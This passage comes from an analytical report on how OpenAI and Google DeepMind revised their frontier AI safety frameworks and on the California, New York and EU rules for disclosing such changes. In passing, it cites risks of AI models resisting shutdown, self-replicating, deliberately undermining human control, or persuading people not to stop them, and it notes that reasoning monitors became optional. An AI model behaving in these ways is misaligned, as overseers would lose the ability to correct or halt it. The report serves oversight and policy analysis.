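| 5 | Introduces research categories | Two autonomy risks lose their old status |
| 6 | Gives more detail on testing methods | Ends the general promise to test fine-tuned models |
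| 7 | Provides safeguard guidelines for each risk | Adds detail |
| 8 | Establishes two kinds of report | Replaces the scorecard |
| 9 | Clarifies how to judge safeguards | Ends the retesting of models with safeguards in place |
| 10 | "Deprioritizes" safety drills | Drops them |
| 11 | Clarifies the focus on marginal risk | Lets OpenAI adjust safeguards because of a rival |
| 12 | Clarifies governance | Weakens duties to inform directors and staff |

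Entry 4 shows OpenAI openly loosening its framework. OpenAI wrote that it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Under the new criteria, a tracked harm must, among other things, be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI had said what it was removing, so people could argue about it the next day. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI found the change reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the criterion, arguing that a sufficiently persuasive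 model could talk people out of stopping it, so the harm might be beyond remedy after all.

The changelog also discloses the change to safety drills, though it uses the word "deprioritize" for what is a deletion. In the Beta, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) was to call for drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, to let staff practise responding to a fast-moving emergency and to test how the company held up under business pressure. Version 2 mentions drills only in the changelog, where OpenAI says it is shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming of its safeguards. Red-teaming can show whether a filter works, but it doesn't give managers practice in deciding what to do when one fails.

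In entry 5 of the changelog, OpenAI lists self-replication and long-range autonomy among the areas it is introducing, but both had been part of model autonomy, a category the Beta tracked. Under the Beta, a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction rated "critical", which barred further development until safeguards lowered the rating. Version 2 tracks only one part of model autonomy, AI self-improvement. Self-replication and long-range autonomy became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI does write plainly in the changelog that it is "moving" nuclear and radiological risks. A box in the body of the document explains what happened to model autonomy, but someone who read only the changelog would think that OpenAI had added two autonomy risks.

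### How the "medium" limit ended

Under the Beta's main rule on releases, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. To apply the rule, staff would run the same tests twice, once without safeguards and once with them.

In version 2, OpenAI can deploy a model that reaches the High threshold only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The model does not have to be scored again with the safeguards in place and fall below a set level. The SAG assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and leadership makes the final decision.

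In the changelog, OpenAI says it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". It doesn't mention that "medium" had been the highest rating at which it could release a model, so someone who read only the changelog would conclude that OpenAI had deleted two unused labels. OpenAI may have meant that its staff only had to act when a model went above "medium", which is fair, but "medium" was then still the threshold for action.

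The other half of the change appears seven entries later, where OpenAI says it is moving beyond the "flawed approach" of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model. A reader would have to connect the two entries and know the old rule to understand the change. OpenAI's announcement said only that the company had "streamlined" its levels to two. Goldman and Kahn explained that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate precautions.

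It is less certain whether the new rule is weaker in practice. Mowshowitz called it "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but also wrote that it was not a functional change, because under both versions OpenAI would respond to a high risk by adding safeguards until the risk went away. Suppose a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and expert testers could still extract that help after OpenAI had trained the model to refuse. On a strict reading of the Beta, the model would be rated "high" on the second test and would stay unreleased, or perhaps go only to trusted users. Under version 2, OpenAI could argue that monitoring and account bans would catch malicious users in time. The new standard can permit a release that the old one ruled out, so the change counts as a loosening.

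OpenAI had a reasonable case for the new method. A model that refuses every test question would look safe on the second test, even if a jailbreak could quickly undo the refusals. Under Version 2, OpenAI asks staff to identify how the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each route and measure how well each one works. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought this was clearer thinking than the Beta's. But he noted that OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

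The practical meaning of "high" has changed too. Under the Beta, OpenAI could not release a model rated high until the rating came down. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (July 2026) reported that the company was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. That rating is supposed to trigger tighter security and other protections, but OpenAI can release the model without lowering it.

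### If a rival releases a dangerous system

Entry 11 of the changelog has the largest gap between description and effect. In it, OpenAI says it is clarifying its "focus on marginal risk" (the danger its own model would add to what already exists) and outlining an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a highly capable system. The Beta contained nothing on this subject. The new section lets OpenAI change the level of safeguards it requires when a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable protections.

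OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's similar footnote of October 2024 does not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards more protective than a rival's.

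The public acknowledgement is the only notice of a weakened safeguard that OpenAI promises in version 2. This notice matters because OpenAI could make the adjustment without editing the framework, so comparing versions would not reveal it. OpenAI sets no minimum period between the acknowledgement and the adjustment, and does not promise to name the rival.

A second passage about rivals, which has no such condition, requires the SAG to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. That includes what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. If a competitor's chatbot already gave novices dangerous help with chemistry, the SAG could consider that in an ordinary release decision and find OpenAI's safeguards sufficient. The framework doesn't explain how this passage relates to the stricter section, though OpenAI might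 say that any real reduction in safeguards would fall under that section.

OpenAI was more candid in the announcement than in the changelog, writing that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The change therefore counts as recorded, and critics noticed it immediately. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said in a LinkedIn message quoted by Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk nonprofit, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

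Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. He reasoned that if a reckless release has already made a danger widely available, a second company adds less to it, and that having to acknowledge an adjustment would draw attention to the reckless company. He wanted OpenAI to name that company and say exactly which commitment it was setting aside. He also suggested something like a trusted third party to compare the safeguards, because two companies could otherwise each claim that the other had gone first.

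### Four promises missing from the changelog

Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's changelog because it was incomplete. A comparison of the full texts shows that OpenAI dropped or narrowed at least four of the Beta's specific commitments in version 2 without clearly saying so in either the changelog or the announcement.

In the Beta, OpenAI promised independent audits of its scorecard evaluations and safeguards, at a frequency set by the SAG. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside tests of safeguards, and the SAG "may opt" to seek independent opinions. The remaining firm commitment to outside auditors concerns computer security.

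OpenAI still used outside reviewers in some cases. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes how METR examined the company's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was releasing publicly. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. The review resembled the methodology reviews that the Beta counted as audits, but OpenAI's guidelines limited METR to suggestions the company could carry out within 14 business days. Version 2 also lets OpenAI choose when to have such a review, so outsiders cannot call it a breach if OpenAI skips one.

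**Monthly reports.** The Preparedness team no longer has to report every month to the SAG, leadership and the board. Instead, staff write a Capabilities Report before OpenAI deploys a model and, if the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report. In the changelog, OpenAI presented both reports as new. In the announcement, it said that Capabilities Reports were formerly the "Preparedness Scorecard". OpenAI did not mention the monthly report in either document.

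The old schedule was useful between releases, when a dangerous model might exist only inside the company. The Beta also stated that directors would receive the documents without having to ask. Version 2 drops that statement, though it gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and the power to require reports.

Under the Beta, OpenAI would test its models as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Version 2 ties testing mainly to deployment. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will choose a suitable checkpoint to test during development.

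A model whose compute grew eightfold during training would have passed through three doublings. The Beta's rule would have required tests along the way, while version 2 might require only one round, just before release. OpenAI says in its introduction that new reasoning methods can produce better models without as much training. That makes compute a poorer guide to ability and would have been a good reason to replace the rule, but OpenAI never said that it had done so. A reader of the announcement would probably have expected more testing, since OpenAI promised "more frequent testing" in one of its headings.

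**Tests of fine-tuned models.** Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrow set of examples. A malicious user could fine-tune a model to remove its refusals or make it better at a harmful task. In the Beta, OpenAI said it would test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, without safeguards, to approximate the worst known case. Version 2 requires testing a version that very rarely refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting tools. It mentions fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released".

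Testing a version of the model without refusals shows what it can already do, but may not show what it could do after training on a few thousand virology examples. In the changelog entry, OpenAI says only that it is giving "more detail" on its approach and will consider "a range of techniques", so readers could not tell from the entry that OpenAI had narrowed its old promise.

### Adler's objection

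Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change to fine-tuning within a day. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X. As he read version 2, OpenAI would now test fine-tuned models only when it planned to release their weights. The text includes an "e.g.", so testing could also cover other cases, such as a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on OpenAI's servers, but version 2 dropped the firm commitment to test fine-tuned models for every tracked risk.

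Adler's main complaint was that OpenAI had not been clear enough about backing away from its commitment. He accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, and thought it better for OpenAI to withdraw a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. He also told his followers that he was glad to see an updated framework, which had probably taken a lot of work and which nobody had strictly required.

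Goldman and Kahn quoted Adler's criticism without any answer from OpenAI, and the company seems not to have replied publicly since. Its tests of gpt-oss-120b were consistent with the narrower promise. METR reports that OpenAI fine-tuned the model for misuse to see whether it could reach the High threshold, and that the experiments covered cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks, two of the three tracked categories.

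The other three missing promises attracted less attention. Goldman and Kahn did not mention them. Mowshowitz criticized the conditions attached to outside evaluation but not the disappearance of the audits, and his long comparison does not mention the monthly reports or the doubling rule. He did notice that OpenAI had stopped treating "unknown unknowns" as a separate category. The Beta committed staff to continually looking for dangers that nobody had yet described. Version 2 allows them to add a new risk once they have identified it, which he considered a completely different approach.

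### The thresholds themselves

OpenAI also rewrote the definitions of its remaining risk levels. In the changelog, it explains in general terms what High and Critical mean, but doesn't compare the old and new wording for each risk.

The biggest change is to the "critical" threshold for AI research. In the Beta, a model was critical if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a task. In version 2, it must amount to a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Mowshowitz judged the old threshold to be well below the new one. He calculated that at the faster pace, OpenAI could produce at least three generations of models before it knew it had crossed the threshold, although he had heard that the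 company meant the speed measure only as a backstop.

OpenAI also removed two triggers for biological and chemical risk. The Beta rated a model "high" if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, and "critical" if it enabled anyone to create a known one. The definitions in version 2 cover help for experts only when the threat is "highly dangerous", and they rate help for novices as High. Mowshowitz wrote that these thresholds had been strengthened, and he was right in one respect, because OpenAI now measures the help against tools available in 2021 instead of those available at the time. Even a careful reader could miss the two deletions, since the new definitions are clearer and keep much of the old language.

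Some changes made the framework stricter, and the changelog omitted several of these too. Version 2 lowered the Beta's threshold for rating a model "critical" in cybersecurity from finding and exploiting flaws across all software projects to doing so in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI also extended the framework to powerful AI agents that it uses only internally and promised to investigate employees' reports that it had broken the policy.

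### How OpenAI can revise version 2

The new procedure takes up three sentences in an appendix. OpenAI calls the framework a living document. Proposed changes go from the SAG to leadership, as in the Beta, and leadership and the board can still act alone and reverse a decision. OpenAI says it "will review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year.

The yearly review is the first in OpenAI's rules for revision to have a fixed interval. But OpenAI did not promise to publish the outcome, and a review can end with no changes. If a year passed without a new version, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reviewed the framework and left it unchanged or had skipped the review.

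OpenAI no longer requires people who propose a change to make a written case with the evidence for and against it, and does not say who may propose one. The Beta promised staff access to reports and decisions. Now they may only request a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, which would not necessarily include a decision to rewrite the policy. In the changelog, OpenAI describes these changes only as "Clarify the governance process".

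OpenAI still did not promise the public notice of revisions, a changelog or an archive. The framework's section on public disclosures covers test results for major releases. Even so, in April 2025 the company published the new text with an announcement and a list of changes, and the old file stayed online.

One provision could force OpenAI to revise its framework. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt the model's development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and version 2 contains none. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Like Anthropic in 2023, it would have to add to its rules before continuing, but it did not promise to publish the new safeguards first.

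Mowshowitz doubted that the revised framework would constrain OpenAI under pressure. The company had changed it right before releasing a new model, o3, and he expected that in a conflict, leadership could alter the requirements and then proceed. He credited OpenAI with not pretending otherwise.

### Google DeepMind's version of February 2025

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced three "key updates": recommended security levels for each capability threshold, a more consistent procedure for applying safeguards at release, and an approach to "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Semafor also described the update as a set of additions, including techniques for dealing with deceptive models.

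These changes improved the framework. The 2024 text had not settled which thresholds required which protections, and version 2.0 settled much of this. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that they have reduced the risk far enough), and a governance body must find it adequate before general release. Google DeepMind also named the councils that might approve its response when a model triggered a warning test.

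The document has no changelog, but Google DeepMind explains two changes in footnotes. In one, it says that the new release procedure grew out of an earlier level of safeguards. In the other, it says that it removed the autonomy domain because the new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk. The last page, under "Updates and changes", has a link to version 1.0 and a note that the company corrected a link to its AI principles on 21 March 2025. That page describes no changes to the policy itself.

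The table follows several provisions through the three versions.

| Subject | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When to test | Aim of every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Regularly", and after exceptional gains | Full assessment at a model's first external release, then after significant gains |
| Safeguards not ready | "Would" pause or use additional protocols | "May" pause | No mention of a pause |
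| Other developers | No condition | Adoption of the protocols "may depend" on them | Their models count when judging safeguards |
| Bodies that review decisions | None named | Three councils named as examples | "Appropriate" bodies, unnamed |
| Future reviews | Periodic | Periodic | Update at least once a year |
| Publishing revisions | "Substantive" ones, "as appropriate" | The same | No promise |
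| Old versions | None existed | Link to version 1.0 | Links to versions 1.0 and 2.0 |

Google DeepMind removed the testing interval in February without noting the change in a footnote or in the announcement. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gave the interval only as an aim, so removing it was not strictly a loosening. But outsiders lost the only numbers they could have compared with the company's conduct, and nobody can show that a company has failed to test "regularly".

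The change from "would" to "may" is more serious, because it weakened the firmest passage in the 2024 text. Google DeepMind had said that it would pause or adopt additional protocols if safeguards were not ready. In version 2.0, the company wrote that its response plan "may involve" a pause until it can apply adequate safeguards, and it did not record the change anywhere. It would probably still take some precautions, but it no longer had to take either of the two measures it had named.

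Version 2.0 also removed a threshold for biology. Version 1.0 had one level for models that help amateurs make known biological weapons and another for models that help experts create new ones. Version 2.0 covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, but set a single level, for help to a "low-resourced actor". A model that was useful only to well-funded experts would no longer clearly reach any threshold for these weapons.

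### "May depend" on other developers

Version 2.0 added a condition to the whole framework. Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do little good unless every leading developer uses them. A thief who cannot steal one company's model weights can steal a similar model from a competitor with weaker security. The company concluded that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

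Google DeepMind did not say how many competitors would have to fall short for the condition to be met, who would decide that they had, or whether it would tell the public. OpenAI's clause, published two months later, at least requires a public acknowledgement and safeguards stronger than the rival's.

In its announcement, Google DeepMind wrote that the value of one company's security measures would fall significantly if others did not adopt them, and called for collective effort. It did not mention the conclusion it drew from this in the framework, that it might decline to follow its own protocols. The sentence stating that conclusion therefore counts as an unrecorded loosening, even though it is on the framework's first page.

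### Google DeepMind's version of September 2025

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed a sentence saying it might not adopt its safeguards if other organizations did not adopt similar ones. It still wrote that the safeguards would protect society only if other organizations provided similar protection. Taken alone, the removal made the framework stricter.

The new criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable also take competitors into account. For misuse, the company may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept security below the recommended level if, for example, that security matches what others apply to comparable models, whereas under OpenAI's clause matching others would not be enough.

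The earlier version already allowed lower security for a model no more capable than others that were widely available, but its example concerned models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The example in version 3.0 is publicly available models with weaker security, with no mention of whether they have done harm. This change made it easier to cite a competitor's weaker security as a reason for lower security.

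Google DeepMind also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). It covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months earlier. Google DeepMind extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and said it had "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with models that might resist shutdown and also reported the new manipulation category.

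The changes described as "sharpened" include removals. Version 3.0 drops the cybersecurity level for models that drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organizations. The remaining level used to require a tenfold saving in cost or resources for serious attacks. It now requires enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which could be stricter or looser depending on how the company measures harm.

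For AI research, Google DeepMind's February text covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially, for example by doubling its pace. The September text covers a model that "has been used" to do so, and gives no figure. A newly trained model could have crossed the February threshold based on its test results, but to cross the September one it apparently has to have accelerated research already, by which time staff will have been using it widely. The company said it could use evidence of its own progress because it did not expect other groups to put much more effort into such research than it did. That supports using the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should no longer cover models that could speed up research but haven't yet done so.

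Google DeepMind's September revision strengthened its treatment of misalignment in one way and weakened it in another. It added a significant new commitment to make safety cases for internal use, but it made the separate section on models that might undermine human control "illustrative only". In February, the safeguard listed in that section was to monitor a model's written reasoning and use the monitor in high-stakes deployments. In September, such monitoring "may be applied". A footnote in the February version had justified removing the autonomy domain by pointing to this section. Google DeepMind thus moved most of the autonomy risk into a new section and then made that section's safeguards optional, a combined result that neither announcement shows.

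Version 3.0 has Google DeepMind's first real update procedure. The company will update the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own compliance, has become seriously inadequate. This is a stronger promise than OpenAI's yearly review, because outsiders could see if a year passed without an update. Staff will assess the framework's adequacy and the company's compliance. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will then review the assessment and the new text, but it is unclear whether they could reject a change.

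The same revision removed the "Future work" section, which contained the promise to publish substantive revisions. That promise was weak, but it had been the only commitment to tell the public about changes. Google DeepMind did not replace it with a promise to publish the yearly update or the assessment. Under the heading "Past Updates and Changes", the company links to the two earlier versions but does not list what changed.

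On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added a section on version 3.1 to its September 2025 announcement and marked the page as updated. The new section is dated, but there is no marked-up comparison with the earlier version of the page, so a reader who wants to know exactly what the company announced in September needs an older copy.

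## Legal duties to publish and explain changes, 2025 and 2026

Only the companies' own rules applied when they made most of the revisions described so far. European rules on such revisions began to apply in August 2025, California's began on 1 January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. These rules set out what a company must disclose when it changes its framework, but none of them forbids weakening it.

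The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes as voluntary, offers one way to show that they are doing so. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the code.

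| | California (SB 53) | EU code | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes covered | Material ones | Any update | Material ones |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | Five business days after internal approval | 30 days after the change |
| Recipient | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public; the regulator may also require a copy |
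| Form | New text on the company's website | Unredacted text for the AI Office | New text on the company's website |
| Reasons | A justification | How and why the framework changed | A justification |
| Changelog and version number | Neither | Both, with the date | Neither |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | None in the code; fines under the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
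| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | 1 January 2027 |

### How the three sets of rules work

SB 53's 30 days for publishing a change start when the company makes it, so the company could apply new rules for up to a month while only the old ones were public. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled this out by requiring the company to amend the text before acting on a change. SB 53 also requires a company to publish its framework and comply with it, which could be read strictly as forbidding such a delay, but the 30-day allowance would then have little purpose.

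Only California's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company is also liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which may be the more important provision. It is therefore unlawful for a company to break a promise that is still in its framework. This makes the promises more credible, but it also gives a company a reason to remove a promise before breaking it.

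The EU code requires the most detailed record of changes but makes the least of it public. A signatory must write a changelog entry for every update, however small. It must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the complete text within five business days of the update being "confirmed", meaning approved under the company's own rules. The company has to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. That summary does not have to include the changelog, so the AI Office could hold a full list of loosened commitments that the public cannot read.

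The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A missing changelog entry would only weaken a signatory's evidence that it was complying with the Act.

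New York copied California's rule on changes almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that this version cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York requires a little more detail in the framework itself, which gives outsiders more to compare. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each required subject, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them.

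New York can also add to its rules more easily than California can. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations and may require companies to send it their frameworks. The office could probably also require a changelog. California relies on recommendations to its legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. Those recommendations, due every year from January 2027, cover which models and developers fall under the law, but not the meaning of "material modification".

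Two New York State Senate bills would go further. One, introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes, would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, which would limit how far a company could weaken its own. The other would require companies to hire an outside verifier every year to report whether they had followed their frameworks and where the wording needed to be clearer.

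### What makes a change "material"

Neither state defines "material". In American securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set that test in 1976 in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. A court could adapt it by asking what a reasonable reader would want to know about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but nothing in SB 53 directs a court to do so.

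The company makes the first judgment, because it decides whether to publish a justification. The attorney general can disagree and sue, and a court would then decide. But the attorney general has to notice the change first, and the company does not have to list its changes. An employee might point it out, since SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general.

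On 14 May 2025, Anthropic used a footnote to narrow the group of insiders its security standard covered, excluding people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. The change is a useful test of SB 53, which was then still a bill, if we assume that the bill had been law and that the RSP had been Anthropic's framework under it.

The change seems material, because anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's security would want to know whom the standard left out. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the security of weights against "internal or external parties", and the new footnote excluded some internal parties. Outsiders also did not know how many people had that access. Anthropic could have argued that the change was immaterial, because it called the revision minor, left the rest of the security standard alone, and considered theft by employees a lesser danger.

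Anthropic would have easily met the duty to publish and explain the change, since it published a redline and its reasons. A less open company could have waited until 13 June, three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. Under the EU code, if Anthropic had approved the change on 14 May, the AI Office would have received it by 21 May, the day before the release.

The laws would have been more useful on Ryan Greenblatt's question of whether Anthropic had met the old standard before lowering it. If it had not, California could have sought a penalty for the breach even though the company had since changed the rule. Anthropic's justification for the change would not have had to mention the breach. The EU code would have required Anthropic to record the breach and the reasons for it in its next yearly assessment of the framework, but not to publish that assessment.

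Material changes are harder to spot in large rewrites. In February 2025, Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may" in its language on pausing, which looks material, but it made many other changes at the same time. SB 53 requires a justification but not a list of changes, so a company could justify a rewrite in general terms and never mention the clause that mattered. The attorney general might argue that every material change needs its own justification, but someone would still have to find the clause.

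### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk of AI systems sabotaging work or escaping control. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

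In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic explains that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation. SB 53 and the RSP also use the term "catastrophic risk" differently. In SB 53, it means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The RSP uses it for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence.

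OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to legal obligations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but the new document includes "harmful manipulation". The new document sets no risk tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

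OpenAI published this document almost five months after SB 53 took effect, without saying what had served as its framework in the meantime. If it was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI moved its legal promises from one document to another in May, which would arguably be a material modification in itself.

Google appears to have no separate document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, tentatively welcomes this. The researcher had previously argued that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to split theirs. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) supports the view that one document is enough, since it combines the EU code's requirements with common features of the voluntary policies.

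If the Frontier Safety Framework is also the framework that SB 53 requires Google to publish, the law covers material changes to it. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, raised the recommended security for models that reach the misuse thresholds and added measures against insiders. The law makes no exception for changes that tighten a framework, so Google probably had until 17 May to publish a justification. Google explained the new version in an addition to its seven-month-old announcement of the previous one, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this was the only version without a press release. SB 53 requires companies to publish justifications "clearly and conspicuously", and an addition to an old page barely meets that requirement.

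### OpenAI's rules for changing its legal framework

The Frontier Governance Framework ends with a two-page section headed "Framework change management". It lists seven people or groups who may propose changes: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process with other staff and determines which updates the document needs. Giving lawyers this role makes sense for a document written to satisfy laws, but they may care more about whether a change is legal than about whether it makes the models less safe.

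OpenAI's rules under the heading "Update and approval process" do not name anyone who approves a change. OpenAI will present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, "for oversight". It does not say whether they see an update before it takes effect or whether they can reject it. The EU code requires a framework to explain how the company determines that an update has been approved. OpenAI describes the public document as a summary of its EU framework, so the version for the AI Office may name the approver.

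OpenAI promises to record material updates and its reasons for them in a changelog, and to publish this within 30 days. This is an improvement, since neither version of the Preparedness Framework promised the public notice or a list of changes. A changelog is also more than SB 53 requires. But OpenAI does not define "material", and it does not promise to give earlier notice, publish a redline, or keep old versions online.

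A hypothetical edit shows how much depends on that word. Under the framework, a model reaches Tier 2 for cyberattacks if, among other things, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". If the head of Preparedness proposed deleting "reasonably", the edit would loosen the framework, because a model might then have to defeat better defences before it counted as Tier 2.

1. The legal department reviews the proposal. Since it oversees the process, it presumably also decides whether the edit is material.
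2. If it decides that the edit is material, the committee and the Irish board see it, and the public gets a changelog entry with reasons within 30 days.
3. If it considers the edit a clarification, OpenAI's rules require neither step. The new wording appears in the published document, and readers have to spot the missing word.
4. In both cases, the EU code requires a changelog entry and a copy for the AI Office within five business days of approval.

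OpenAI will also assess the framework at least every 12 months, taking account of new laws, changes in its models' abilities, incidents elsewhere in the industry and other companies' practices. It does not promise to publish the assessment. For EU purposes, if OpenAI finds it has not followed the framework, it will write and carry out a remediation plan and "update the FGF as appropriate". It could therefore respond to a broken rule by changing its conduct, the rule or both.

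Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework describes the risk tiers, the protection of model weights and the response to incidents, but not how the company changes the document. SB 53 requires the framework itself to explain this, and Anthropic has the same 30-day deadline as OpenAI for material changes. The RSP's voluntary rule is stricter than this legal minimum, requiring board approval and publication by the day a change takes effect. At OpenAI, by contrast, the legal document has the stronger rule on public notice. At least in early 2026, readers could not easily download Anthropic's legal document or copy its text, which made changes awkward to track.

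### Does the duty to explain reach the voluntary policies?

When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic said SB 53 would ensure that companies' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Whether this holds for the commitments in the RSP and the Preparedness Framework depends on what counts as a company's "frontier AI framework".

The companies can argue that their voluntary policies fall outside the duty. SB 53 requires each of them to publish "a" framework, and OpenAI has stated that the Frontier Governance Framework is the one. If that document covers all ten required subjects, OpenAI has met the requirement, and the law doesn't cover anything else it publishes. There is also a practical reason to accept this argument. If the law covered the voluntary policies, companies could be penalized for breaking promises they never had to make, so they would have reason to promise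 less.

The opposing argument relies on the California Legislature's definition of a frontier AI framework as written technical and organizational procedures for handling catastrophic risks. The definition does not depend on what the company calls the document, and Anthropic introduces the RSP as its "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The legislature also used the term for the voluntary policies, writing in its findings that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frontier AI frameworks. It told courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

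The documents are partly linked. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it makes decisions about model releases. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal governance, among other subjects, so a change to that appendix might count as a change to the legal framework. Anthropic writes that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements", and lists the RSP and the compliance framework under one heading on its page of voluntary commitments.

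The companies' reading seems more likely to prevail when the legal document is complete in itself, because the reading then gives the word "a" its ordinary meaning and the document still covers every required subject. The reading is weaker where the legal document relies on the voluntary one for content, as OpenAI's does on governance.

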